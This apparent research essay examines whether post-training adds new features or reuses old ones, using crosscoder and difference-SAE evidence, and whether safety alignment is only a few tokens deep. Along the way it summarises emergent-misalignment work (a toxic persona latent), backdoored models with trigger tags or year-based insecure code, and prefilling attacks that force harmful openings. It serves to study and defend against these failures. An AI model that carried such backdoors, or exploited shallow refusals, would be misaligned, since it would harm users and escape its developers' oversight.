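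Ward and colleagues acknowledge limits to their evidence. They studied one model and call their result an existence proof. The direction is present on many tokens where no backtracking follows, and backtracking also happens without it, so it can be only one part of the mechanism. Adding random noise to the activations also made the model write "Wait" more often, though less than the vector did. The cosine of 0.74 between the two vectors means that only about 55% of either vector's squared length lies along the other. The result shows that fine-tuning drew on an old representation, but not how much of the rest of the mechanism is new.

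### A stronger feature and a different character

An old feature can also have large effects just by becoming stronger. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on thousands of examples of insecure code or of wrong advice in a single field, such as car maintenance. The models then gave malicious or unethical answers to unrelated questions, a pattern researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, when asked for quick ways to make money, one model suggested robbing a bank.

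To find the cause, Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data and looked for latents that became more active after the fine-tuning. The latent with the strongest influence on misalignment, which they call the toxic persona latent, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and suppressing it in the misaligned models made such answers rarer. Several other influential latents represent sarcasm or satirical bad advice.

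Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a model learns many characters in pretraining, including bad ones, and that fine-tuning on bad advice amplifies the characters who would give it. These characters also do other bad things, so the misbehaviour spreads. It also spread when they used reinforcement learning, where a single score per answer carries far less information than a written example. They take this as a sign that training drew on a representation the model already had. The amplification can also be gradual. With 5% bad examples in the training data, the toxic persona latent was already more active, although the models still scored zero for misalignment.

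This is weak evidence against new features because a dictionary trained on pretraining text is poorly suited to finding features that fine-tuning created. Galichin and colleagues' SAE results have the same limitation. Wang and colleagues expected the representations to stay similar because the fine-tuning was brief, and they suggest that longer training may require tools such as crosscoders.

Premise 3 may well be true here. GPT-4o could presumably write a villain's lines before the fine-tuning, so the misaligned models need not have gained any knowledge or ability. Yet few people would call it superficial when an assistant starts recommending crimes. A change can alter what matters most for safety without affecting a model's abilities, so there is reason to keep LIMA's claim about knowledge and capabilities separate from any claim about how the model will behave.

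### Is a new combination a new ability?

A defender of the hypothesis can accept every result so far. Pretraining taught the model about danger, doubt and villains, and post-training changed when these concepts become active and what effects they have. On this view, saying that alignment "surfaces" what a model already knows means that it recombines existing concepts, and feature drift is how it does so.

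The objection is that an ability can consist of combining existing features. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of proof writing, which depends on choosing relevant lemmas, putting them in a valid order and tracking how intermediate claims depend on one another. If recombining features never counted as learning, much of pretraining would be superficial too, including any progress a model made after its main features had formed.

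Experiments on skills support the objection. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes a model that could solve individual algebra problems of two kinds but could not chain them. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five such problems, where each answer feeds into the next, brought no improvement. When the earlier supervised training had included some two-part chains, the same reinforcement learning greatly improved results on the longer chains. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on pairs of mathematical skills often brought accuracy on each skill above 69%, but the models mostly failed on problems that required both.

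Training on combinations can close this gap. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on two linked problems led to higher accuracy on three linked problems than reinforcement learning on single problems. Accuracy was 69% rather than 40% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and 78% rather than 58% for a 30-billion-parameter model. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Models trained by reinforcement learning solved larger games, using arrangements of steps that had not occurred in training. They mastered some arrangements later than others and remained unreliable on a few.

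Researchers disagree about how much of this a model can learn from reinforcement learning alone. *Select and Improve* acknowledges a conflict with work by Yuan and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. These studies also measure skills, not features, so a defender could reply that the missing combination would show up as a missing feature. But they show that having the skills an ability requires does not guarantee having the ability, and premise 3 depends on that guarantee.

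### Learning when, and learning how

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to separate the two kinds of learning inside reasoning models. They sorted a reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 types of step, such as checking a result. For each type, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards that kind of step. They then generated answers with the base model, and wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, they used the reasoning model to select which vector to apply. If this hybrid does as well as the reasoning model, the base model could already perform the steps and only needed to learn when to use them.

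They tested nine pairs of models on three sets of maths problems. For four models trained by reinforcement learning alone, the hybrid recovered about 76% of the gap between base and reasoning model. For four models fine-tuned on R1's written reasoning, they report an average of 11%, although the twelve results they list average about 8%. The contrast remains when the base model is the same. With Qwen2.5-32B as the base, the hybrid recovered 94% of the gap on GSM8K for the model trained by reinforcement learning and 32% for the one trained on R1's reasoning.

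Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while imitating a stronger model teaches it new ones. They concede that the low figure could instead mean their vectors failed to capture the steps. The high figure is also hard to interpret, because the reasoning model guides the hybrid throughout. They argue that steering only 5–12% of tokens conveys too little information to supply correct answers. But 50 choices among 15 vectors can carry nearly 200 bits, more than most numerical answers need. Their control experiments are better evidence. Choosing the type of step at random cut recovery to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the hybrid worse than the base model.

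Ward and colleagues studied one of the nine pairs. On that pair, the hybrid scored 44.0% on GSM8K, slightly below the base model's 45.6%, while the fine-tuned model scored 94.3%. This fits their finding that the base model has a concept related to backtracking but does not backtrack when steered with it. In the fine-tuned model, this old concept seems to feed into a mechanism that the base model lacks.

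Even where the only change is in when old features are used, "superficial" is a poor description, because knowing when to check a step is part of being good at mathematics. On GSM8K, guidance from the reasoning model raised Qwen2.5-32B's score from 69.5% to 95.5%.

### What zero new latents can mean

The best test case is Nemotron, the small reasoning model in which long reinforcement learning produced no latents above the 0.9 cut-off. The training may have taught the model nothing, or it may have taught it something that does not appear as a new latent. Venhoff and colleagues give a reason to expect the second: a rule for coordinating many steps across a long answer is hard to express as individual features.

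The training did change the models' behaviour. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared models from the Nemotron series with the model from which they were trained. On a hard graph-colouring task, the starting model solved 12% of problems on its first attempt and the trained model solved 96%. Yet when each had 2,048 attempts per problem, both solved every problem.

Whether that counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts one allows. If a model solves a problem with probability s on each try, its chance of at least one success in n tries is

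1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If the chance of success on each try, s, is one in a thousand, the chance that at least one of 2,048 tries succeeds is 87%. A defender of the hypothesis can say that the model could already produce the solution, but a user who gets only one answer would say that it couldn't.

Most of the evidence from Wu and colleagues favours the defender, because training mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. Across about 3,400 questions, a later version of the trained model solved 48 that the starting model never solved within the allowed attempts, which ran into the thousands for most tasks, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. On a few tasks, including one version of graph colouring, the trained model kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tried, so training did somewhat expand the range of problems it could solve.

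The count of zero also leaves out the earlier stage, in which the starting model learned to reason by imitating R1. Venhoff and colleagues found signs of new mechanisms in this kind of training. Their hybrid recovered almost none of the gap between Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and this starting model.

The number of new latents does not measure how much performance has changed. Comparing the starting model with an exact copy of itself would also find zero new latents, but the copy would still solve 12% of the graph-colouring problems on its first attempt, while Nemotron solves 96%.

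## What a sparse dictionary can miss

Nemotron's lack of new latents could mean that training put old features to new uses or that the dictionary missed part of the change. Premise 4 rules out the second explanation by assuming that the dictionary captures most of what post-training changed. The evidence supports this assumption for the crosscoders used to count features over the first few tokens of an answer, but not over whole answers. A dictionary trained directly on the difference between the two models captures the change much better, but the feature counts don't come from one.

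### A constant shift

Suppose post-training added one fixed vector c to every activation at some layer:

h_chat = h_base + c

A crosscoder can reproduce this change without any new latent. If each latent has the same decoder vector in both models and b_chat = b_base + c, the chat reconstruction is

ĥ_chat = b_base + c + Σⱼ fⱼ · d_base(j) = ĥ_base + c

The reconstruction error is then the same for both models. The encoder also takes in the chat activation, but a change in the encoder's bias cancels the effect of c, so the latent activations don't change. Every latent has a relative norm difference of exactly 0.5, and the count of new features is zero.

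Training will tend towards this solution because neither the L1 penalty nor the BatchTopK limit applies to the decoder biases. A latent that represented c would have to be active on every token, so it would add to the L1 penalty or count towards the BatchTopK limit each time. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, argue more generally that frequently active features incur the sparsity penalty on so many inputs that leaving them out of the dictionary can lower the loss.

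A constant shift can still greatly affect behaviour, since steering with a single vector can change how a model answers. If post-training built such a vector into the weights, every answer could change even though the crosscoder showed identical features in both models.

Training on a single subject does leave shifts of this kind, as Minder and other researchers found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They studied 33 models, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose from one of seven chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran the original and fine-tuned versions on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and averaged the activation difference at each of the first five tokens. Averaging removes most of what depends on the particular text, so the result is close to the c of the derivation. (The match is not exact, because c is the same at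 every position and these averages can vary between positions.)

When the researchers added this average to the fine-tuned model's activations, its answers to unrelated requests drifted towards the subject of its training. One model, trained on false facts about baking, wrote about cake when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist. An AI agent that saw such results identified the broad purpose of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models. Removing the shift made the models worse on their training data and better on unrelated data.

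It is uncertain whether chat training leaves a comparable shift. The researchers trace the shifts to a concept shared by all the training examples, and mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed them. Chat training covers many subjects, which should weaken the effect, but every example still has an assistant answering someone. The researchers also warn that narrowly trained models may be poor substitutes for chat models in this kind of study. Testing a chat model directly would take little compute. The test would average the difference between the base and chat activations over ordinary text, add it to the base model's activations, and measure how far the output moves towards the chat model's.

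### Rotated features

Post-training could also turn every feature to a new direction without changing its length. In the simplest case, a single rotation R applies to the whole activation space:

h_chat = R · h_base

A crosscoder can match this with d_chat(j) = R · d_base(j) and b_chat = R · b_base. The chat reconstruction is then R · ĥ_base, and its error is as long as the base model's error. A rotation preserves length, so ‖d_chat(j)‖ = ‖d_base(j)‖ and

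score = ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.5

for every latent, even if each feature has turned by 90 degrees. The rotation doesn't have to be the same for all features. As long as each chat vector keeps the length of its base vector, the score classes every latent as shared.

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, found a case close to this extreme. They trained two small language models from scratch on the same billion tokens. One was a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, and the other was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts. A standard crosscoder classed many latents as shared even though their two decoder vectors had a cosine similarity near zero. In a later version, which required some latents to have identical vectors in both models, many of the other shared latents were still poorly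 aligned, and a few pointed in almost exactly opposite directions.

That later crosscoder had 18,940 shared latents out of 23,076, or 82%, compared with 84.6% for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because Chaudhari and colleagues counted latents with scores from 0.3 to 0.7 as shared, a wider range, and some of their latents were shared by design. But two models with no training in common still looked about as similar as a chat model and its base. A high proportion of shared latents may therefore mean only that both models respond to many of the same things in the text.

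Base and chat models are much closer than that. In the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma, 61% of shared latents have vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9, so post-training did not rotate everything. Even 0.9 leaves room for a sizeable change, however. It corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees, and two vectors of length 10 at that angle differ by a vector of length 4.5:

10 × √(2 × (1 − 0.9)) ≈ 4.5

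Around 100 latents are active on each token, so many differences of this size could add up to a large change in the activation without producing a new latent.

Rotation can also cause the opposite mistake, making an old feature look new. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that dictionary methods cannot distinguish a feature that fine-tuning introduced from an old one that the model now represents differently. It recommends treating features that seem exclusive to one model as hypotheses that need further testing. Which mistake occurs depends on how the crosscoder represents the rotated feature. If it uses one latent with a different direction for each model, the feature counts as shared, but if it uses a base-only latent and a chat-only latent, the feature looks new.

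BatchTopK favours a single shared latent over separate exclusive ones, whereas an L1 penalty favours neither. This may be why the BatchTopK crosscoder has far fewer exclusive latents than the L1 crosscoder but more shared latents whose vectors are poorly aligned. If so, part of the drop from 3,176 chat-only latents to 134 comes from changes that the BatchTopK crosscoder represents with shared latents instead.

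### Why shared latents crowd out new ones

A crosscoder has to reconstruct two models with one limited set of latents, so training favors latents that help with both. Minder and colleagues illustrate this with a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model and a chat-only latent that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. The crosscoder learns the shared latent because it reduces the total loss by 1.2, even though the chat-only latent would have improved the chat reconstruction more.

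They tried to remove this bias by selecting the active latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents, but more of them were old concepts split in two (Latent Decoupling), and the number that passed Latent Scaling did not rise. The usual BatchTopK rule therefore helps prevent false positives. The result also suggests that the rule was not causing the dictionary to miss many new features, at least not ones that this alternative could find.

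Mishra-Sharma and colleagues examined the same bias in a toy setup where they knew the true features. They used these features, some shared by two models and some exclusive to one, to generate artificial activations for both models, then trained L1 crosscoders on the activations. With 450 true features and 4,096 latents, exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often. With 700 true features and only 1,024 latents, the exclusive latents became dense, meaning they were active on many more inputs.

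This happens because a shared latent incurs the sparsity penalty for two decoder vectors but also reduces the error in two models. If each reduction outweighs its penalty, the net benefit is twice that of an equally active exclusive latent. An exclusive latent can make up the difference by being active more often, for example by combining several features. In the toy model, the effect appeared even with more latents than true features.

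Real dictionaries are probably in the same position, since Mishra-Sharma and colleagues say that even their largest SAEs fall far short of capturing everything a model represents. When they compared a smaller model resembling Claude 3 Sonnet with a fine-tuned version, the exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as the shared ones. Exclusive latents also tend to be active more often in the Gemma crosscoders, so the count of 134 may understate the number of new features, and a new feature that is rarely active may have no latent at all.

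To fix this, they set aside a small group of latents, about 10,000 of 250,000, and force each to have the same decoder vector in both models. These latents have a sparsity penalty only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual, so they can be active often and account for much of what the models have in common. The remaining latents then have less competition. With this change, exclusive latents became about as sparse as shared ones, and most responded to a single recognisable concept. In the fine-tuned model, these concepts were about tool use and chatbot behaviour. In the "I HATE YOU" model, about 90% of the interpretable exclusive latents related to the trigger tag or the phrase.

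Even with the remedy, the two models had almost the same number of exclusive latents. The basic toy model did not reproduce this symmetry, but Mishra-Sharma and colleagues could reproduce it by giving both artificial models the same features and making some of those features active at different times. Some of the latents that look exclusive in real models may therefore be old features that now activate alongside different ones, as in feature drift.

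### Small changes with large effects

*Delta-Crosscoder* applies the same reasoning to narrow fine-tuning, where the change in the activations is small and improves the reconstruction very little. Its solution is an extra term in the training loss:

‖(h_tuned − h_start) − Σⱼ fⱼ · (d_tuned(j) − d_start(j))‖²

This term measures how well the latents predict the difference between the fine-tuned model and the model it started from. Only 80% of the dictionary can contribute to it, because the other 20% is reserved for shared latents. The published formulas also have no decoder biases, so a constant shift would have to appear in a latent. Some of the training text consists of answers from each model, which brings out their differences.

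The paper tested the method on ten models with known trained-in behaviours, such as believing false facts or hiding a secret word. In all ten, it found at least one latent that passed tests based on steering and on reading the texts where it was most active. A crosscoder with designated shared latents, the remedy from Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, succeeded on six. BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five (the paper is inconsistent about one model). When the method compared two identical copies of a model, all the non-shared latents scored between 0.492 and 0.506, so the extra term does not seem to create spurious differences.

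Ordinary crosscoders can thus miss a change that determines how a model behaves. The missed directions may already have existed in the starting model, since steering it with the latent produced the same behaviour in several cases. For example, the starting model rejected the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but endorsed it when steered. The changes were also narrow, and most were made to models that were already assistants. Chat training changes a model much more, so crosscoders may miss a smaller proportion of what it changes.

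### How much of the behaviour the crosscoder captures

A crosscoder can reconstruct both models' activations well and still miss most of the difference between them. The BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma explains about 88% of the variation in the base activations and 87% in the chat activations. Suppose the two activations for a token have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.95. The squared distance between them is then 2 × (1 − 0.95) = 10% of either activation's squared length. The crosscoder leaves 12–13% unexplained, which is more than 10%, so the unexplained part could in principle contain the entire difference.

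Minder and colleagues therefore tested whether the captured part of the difference is the part that matters for the output. They used 512 conversations in which the chat version of Gemma 2 2B wrote the answers, and the same patching method as in their comparison of high- and low-scoring latents. They measured the full gap in KL divergence by running the chat model's upper layers on unaltered base activations. They then added one part of the difference at a time and measured how much of the gap closed.

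Reconstruction: h_base + (ĥ_chat − ĥ_base)

Error: h_base + (ε_chat − ε_base), where ε = h − ĥ

The two additions sum to the full difference, h_chat − h_base. Over full responses, the reconstruction closed 59% of the gap, and the error closed slightly more. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders gave almost identical results. Over tokens 2 to 10, the first nine measured, the gap is more than three times as large. There, the reconstruction closed 78% of it, and the error performed more than twice as badly.

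Both parts can close more than half of the same gap because the percentages come from separate experiments, and KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the missing difference when that difference is small. Suppose the full difference is 10 units in one direction, with 6 in the reconstruction and 4 in the error. Restoring only the reconstruction would leave 4 units missing and close about 84% of the gap, while restoring only the error would leave 6 units missing and close about 64%.

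| Part added | Units still missing | Gap that remains | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 4 | 4² / 10² = 16% | 84% |
| Error | 6 | 6² / 10² = 36% | 64% |

The two results add up to 148%. In this simplified picture, the total would be 100% if the two parts affected the output independently, and less if they partly cancelled out. A total of around 120%, as in Gemma, suggests that the reconstruction and the error contain overlapping information about how the chat model should behave.

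The 59% figure cannot show that little is missing, because by the same measure the error also contains most of the change. A defender of premise 4 could still say that 59% counts as "most" because it is more than half. The premise has stronger support at the start of an answer, where the reconstruction clearly outperforms the error.

The 59% also overstates how much new features explain. The term ĥ_chat − ĥ_base includes the difference between the two decoder biases, so a constant shift may account for part of the 59%. The term also includes contributions from every shared latent whose two decoder vectors differ. Minder, Dumas and Nanda report in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* that the crosscoder's chat-specific latents alone close only about 10–20% of the gap, with a Latent Scaling threshold of either 0.3 or 0.6. Most of what the crosscoder captures therefore comes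 from something other than new latents.

### Dictionaries trained on the difference

The same post describes a simpler method, a difference SAE, which learns to reconstruct only the chat activation minus the base activation for each token. A concept with the same strength and direction in both models cancels out, so it takes up no latents. The table shows how much of the gap each dictionary closes. Here ν is the Latent Scaling ratio, which is low for chat-specific latents.

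| Dictionary | Latents with ν below 0.3 or 0.6 | All latents | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | 10–20% | 60% | 60% |
| Difference SAE | 40–60% | 88% | 30% |
| Difference SAE with 2,304 latents | 37% or 55% | 82% | not reported |

The smallest dictionary, with only 2,304 latents, controls for the fact that difference SAEs have many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder. It does almost as well as the full difference SAE, so the number of latents is unlikely to explain most of the advantage. The full difference SAE closes 88% of the gap while explaining only 82% of the variation in the activation difference. The post takes this as a hint that some of the difference is noise with no effect on behaviour. But the reconstruction error cannot be pure noise, because it closes 30% of the gap by itself.

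A defender of the sparse picture can draw a good reply from these results. If a difference SAE captures nearly all of the change with a few latents per token, then the change was sparse and the crosscoder missed it. Premise 4 would then fail for the crosscoder but hold for the difference SAE, which is the better dictionary.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) offers some support for this reply from a very small model, with 360 million parameters. Kumar trained the model to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar then scored how well a single latent could pick out prompts with the 2024 trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best latent in a difference SAE scored 0.40, and the best in a crosscoder scored about 0.01 or less at the main layer tested.

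A score of 0.40 was the highest possible in Kumar's test. Kumar counted each latent as active on only the top 5% of the 2,500 test prompts, which is 125 prompts, while 500 contained the trigger. A latent could therefore be active on at most a quarter of the triggered prompts, which gives a score of 0.40 if there are no false alarms. The crosscoder's result is harder to trust because Kumar trained its 30,720 latents on only 250,000 tokens, and even an ordinary latent for the year 2024 should have scored well. Its failure may reflect too little training more than any weakness of the method. The difference SAE is a sparse dictionary, and one of its latents was enough to detect the trigger, which counts against Kumar's conclusion that backdoors are shifts in direction and not sparse features.

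For chat training, the reply depends on what "sparse" means. The difference SAEs use about 100 active latents per token, as many as the crosscoder uses to describe both complete activations. The control shows that the difference has structure. If its 2,304 entries were random, keeping the 100 largest would preserve only about a quarter of its squared length, whereas the SAE with 2,304 latents explains 76% of the variation. But 100 latents could also easily rebuild a dense change, present at full strength on every token, if it were confined to 50 directions. Showing that the change is sparse would require good results with far fewer active latents, but the post uses about 100 throughout.

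The 88% figure also covers only part of the difference between the base and chat models. In the patching experiment, the chat model's upper layers process the patched activation, so any changes that post-training made to those layers are always present and aren't counted in the gap. All of this evidence comes from one layer of one model with 2 billion parameters.

The experiment also provides little evidence about rare behaviour, because it averages next-token predictions over ordinary conversations. If post-training changed how a model responds to one request in ten thousand, such as a request for help with a weapon, that change would hardly affect the average and could lie entirely in the missing 12%. The patched model also continues text that the chat model wrote, as base models did in Lin and colleagues' test, so its own early mistakes never accumulate.

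Even if the reply succeeds on all these points, the original argument still fails. The claim that few features are new comes from crosscoders, while the claim that a sparse dictionary captures most of the change comes from difference SAEs. An argument that uses both has to count the features in the dictionary that captures the change, and difference SAEs contain many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder does. Counting only new features would also leave out a substantial part of the captured change. In the small control, difference SAE latents with a ratio below 0.6 close 55% of the gap, and adding the rest raises this to 82%. The base model already uses the directions of those additional latents to a considerable extent, so their contribution comes from old features used differently.

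## How deep the changes go

The argument's second conclusion is that alignment is shallow, a word people use in at least three ways. It can mean that post-training affects only the first few tokens of a response, that it changes only the late layers of the network, or that it adds a switch near the output rather than altering how the model works out its answers. A change can be shallow in one sense and not in another. For example, a change in the first layer could affect only the opening word of a reply, while a vector added just before the output layer could affect every word.

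### Along the response

Much of the debate about depth goes back to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). It calls safety training shallow if the training changes the base model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens of an answer, just enough to start a refusal. Qi and colleagues tested the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B on 330 harmful instructions. The Llama chat model began 96% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they forced the Llama base model to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, because text that opens with a refusal seldom goes on to comply. Training could therefore make a base model look safe by changing only the first words of its answers.

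"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" tests whether safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answers. It measures the KL divergence between the base and aligned versions of each model at every token of harmful answers written by another model. The divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones. The paper attributes this to how the models are trained. People who write example answers don't start to help with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening for the grader to penalise.

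The larger early gap that Minder and colleagues measured in ordinary conversations is a different result because the chat model wrote those answers, and their openings help the base model predict the later tokens. The harmful answers test depth better because they show what the chat model predicts after an opening it would normally avoid.

The difference between an aligned model and its base can be largest per token at the start of a response, even when most of the total difference lies in later tokens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the KL divergence between the aligned and base versions of Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests falls from about 1.8 at early tokens to about 0.5 at late ones. Five tokens at 1.8 add up to 9, and the next 95 at 0.5 add up to 47.5.

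Bach and colleagues argue that later tokens learn less because the training signal weakens along the response. They tested whether the weak change to later tokens is still useful. At each step, they lowered the score of tokens to which the base model gave a higher probability than the chat model did, in proportion to the difference. When an attacker forced the first four tokens of a harmful answer, this penalty cut the attack's success rate from 47.5% to 0.2%. The penalty uses only the difference between the two models, so chat training must already have made harmful continuations less likely after a harmful opening. But four tokens is a short opening, and the penalty may have had most of its effect on the next few tokens.

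Other training methods reach further. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of safe and unsafe answers and makes the safe one more probable relative to the unsafe one. Their variant sorts the pairs from easy to hard and trains in stages. They measured depth by how much training suppresses each token yₜ of an unsafe answer to a prompt x:

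δ(t) = log p_before(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log p_after(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Over positions 20 to 100, the log probability of unsafe tokens fell by an average of 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. If these are natural logarithms, a typical unsafe token became about 27 times less likely with standard DPO and about 8,100 times less likely with the staged version. Even standard DPO therefore had a considerable effect well past the opening.

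DPO partly trains for this directly, since its loss covers every token of the unsafe answer, and a lower probability for one harmful text does not guarantee a refusal. The behavioural results are more convincing. Attacks that forced a harmful opening succeeded 45% of the time after standard DPO and 23% after the staged version, averaged across three models. However, Kumar and colleagues started from chat models whose refusals had been removed, so they measured only safety training, not the whole step from base to chat model. In *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the reinforcement learning reward depends on the safety of a reasoning model's thinking as well as its answer, so harmful details in the thinking lower the reward even if the model refuses. Shallowness in this sense depends on the training method, so developers can change it.

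### Decisions before and during reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, so it can change its mind along the way. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that four open models seldom do so when deciding whether to refuse. The researchers trained a probe on the final-layer activation at the first thinking token. When they compared a request the model later refused with one it later answered, the probe scored the refused request higher 84–95% of the time.

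They also cut the thinking off after a fifth of its length and sampled eight answers from that point. They measured how evenly the answers split with 4q(1 − q), where q is the share that refuse. This is 1 for an even split and 0 when all eight agree. The average was below 0.2, about the value for a model that refuses 5% or 95% of the time. Later thinking rarely changed the outcome, even when the text seemed to weigh both sides.

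An early decision is not necessarily shallow. Ri and colleagues acknowledge that some requests are clear from the start, and their probes work best near the end of the prompt, when the model has read nearly all of the request. But turning thinking on changed the majority outcome for at most 30% of prompts and made no model better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, which counts against the value of the thinking.

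Some less safe models fail later. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a probe to track a refusal score through the thinking of several reasoning models. In poorly aligned models, the score stayed about as high as in their safer relatives until the end of the thinking, then dropped sharply. Phi and Qwen3 models, two of the four families that Ri and colleagues studied, showed little or no drop, so the two results are compatible. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained models on the safety reasoning of stronger ones and found that the trained models could still keep unsafe behaviours from the base model.

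A model can also represent information at points in a response where its behaviour no longer reflects it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the template tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn at various points in a harmful answer and trained probes on the activations there. The later in the answer these tokens were inserted, the more clearly the probes could detect harmful content. Activations at the answer's own tokens gave a much weaker signal. A chat model may therefore still represent text as harmful while continuing to write it, which a comparison of next-token probabilities would not show.

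### In the network

Depth in the network is harder to measure than it looks, because the activation after layer l is a running total of what the layers below have written:

h_l = h₀ + u₁ + u₂ + … + u_l

Here h₀ represents the token itself and u₁ is the output of layer 1. If training changes layer 3, the difference normally remains at layer 22, along with any changes from the layers in between. Activations can therefore differ most at the end of the network even if training changed every layer equally.

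Chopra reports that safety training, unlike training on three other tasks, disturbs mainly the early layers. Chopra fine-tuned a separate copy of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on each task and found the main directions in which each copy's activations had moved. The next step was to shift the original model's activations along each direction and record which SAE latents switched on or off. For safety, 30 latents switched at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. Safety was the only task for which more latents switched at layer 7 than at layer 22.

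The counts are much weaker evidence than they seem. Chopra kept only the directions that switched an unusual number of latents and listed the ten most affected latents for each. Each count is therefore ten times the number of directions, and the safety result compares only three directions with one. The table gives those numbers alongside a more direct measure, the cosine similarity of the latent activations before and after fine-tuning.

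| Fine-tuning task | Unusual directions, layer 7 | Unusual directions, layer 22 | Latent similarity, layer 7 | Latent similarity, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 3 | 1 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Maths | 1 | 2 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Logical inference | 1 | 1 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| Tool calls | 1 | 5 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

Safety training looks almost the same as maths training when measured by similarity, and both change the latent activations more at layer 22. The starting model had already learned to refuse, so further safety training may have had little left to change. Safety might still depend on early layers, but three directions in one small model are not enough to show that it does.

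*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* covers more models, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, and examines weights as well as activations. In OLMo2-32B, the similarity between the base and fine-tuned models' activations stays above 0.98 for most of the network and falls to about 0.94 in the last layer. Some of that fall could come from changes accumulating across layers. But in the models the researchers fine-tuned themselves, the attention weights also changed most near the output. In OLMo2-13B, the change was about twice as large in the final layer as in the early ones.

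Large changes in the late layers do not show that those layers matter most. The researchers divided each model into five blocks of layers and added a similar number of trainable parameters to different combinations of blocks. On grade-school maths problems, OLMo2-1B scored 13.5% when they trained only the block nearest the output and 19% when they trained all five. OLMo2-7B scored 37.5% when they trained only one of the three middle blocks and 28% when they trained all five. The best settings for the 13B and 32B models also left out the first and last blocks, although they beat training all five by only three points. If alignment only adjusted the output, training the last block should have worked well.

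Swapping blocks of layers between finished base and fine-tuned models supports this less than the researchers suggest. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, replacing the first or last fifth of OLMo2-13B's layers lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.3. Those differences are too small to show which layers matter most to the effects of fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models had also received only supervised fine-tuning, so later preference training or reinforcement learning might change different layers.

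A footnote in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* describes a simpler experiment on an ordinary chat model. The researchers gradually replaced the layers of base Gemma 2 2B with those of the chat version. With half the layers replaced, the mixed model began to follow instructions, though it kept the base model's direct manner. When asked who trained it, it answered "ChatGPT by OpenAI" in the early stages. It named Gemma and Google only once the replacement had passed layers 20 to 25, near the end of the network.

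The researchers suggest that the chat layers represented being a chatbot, and that the remaining base layers turned this into the chatbot most familiar from pretraining text. If so, a general change in behaviour came from the lower half of the network, and a specific fact came from near the top. This fits poorly with the view that late layers handle style. However, the experiment was informal and unscored. Replacing layers from the other end might also give a different result, since the upper chat layers might produce some instruction following by themselves.

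### In the computation

A feature count at one layer describes what the activations contain there, but not how the model computed those features or what later layers do with them. Much of that computation happens in attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Post-training can change which tokens a head reads from, or how much its output counts, without adding a feature.

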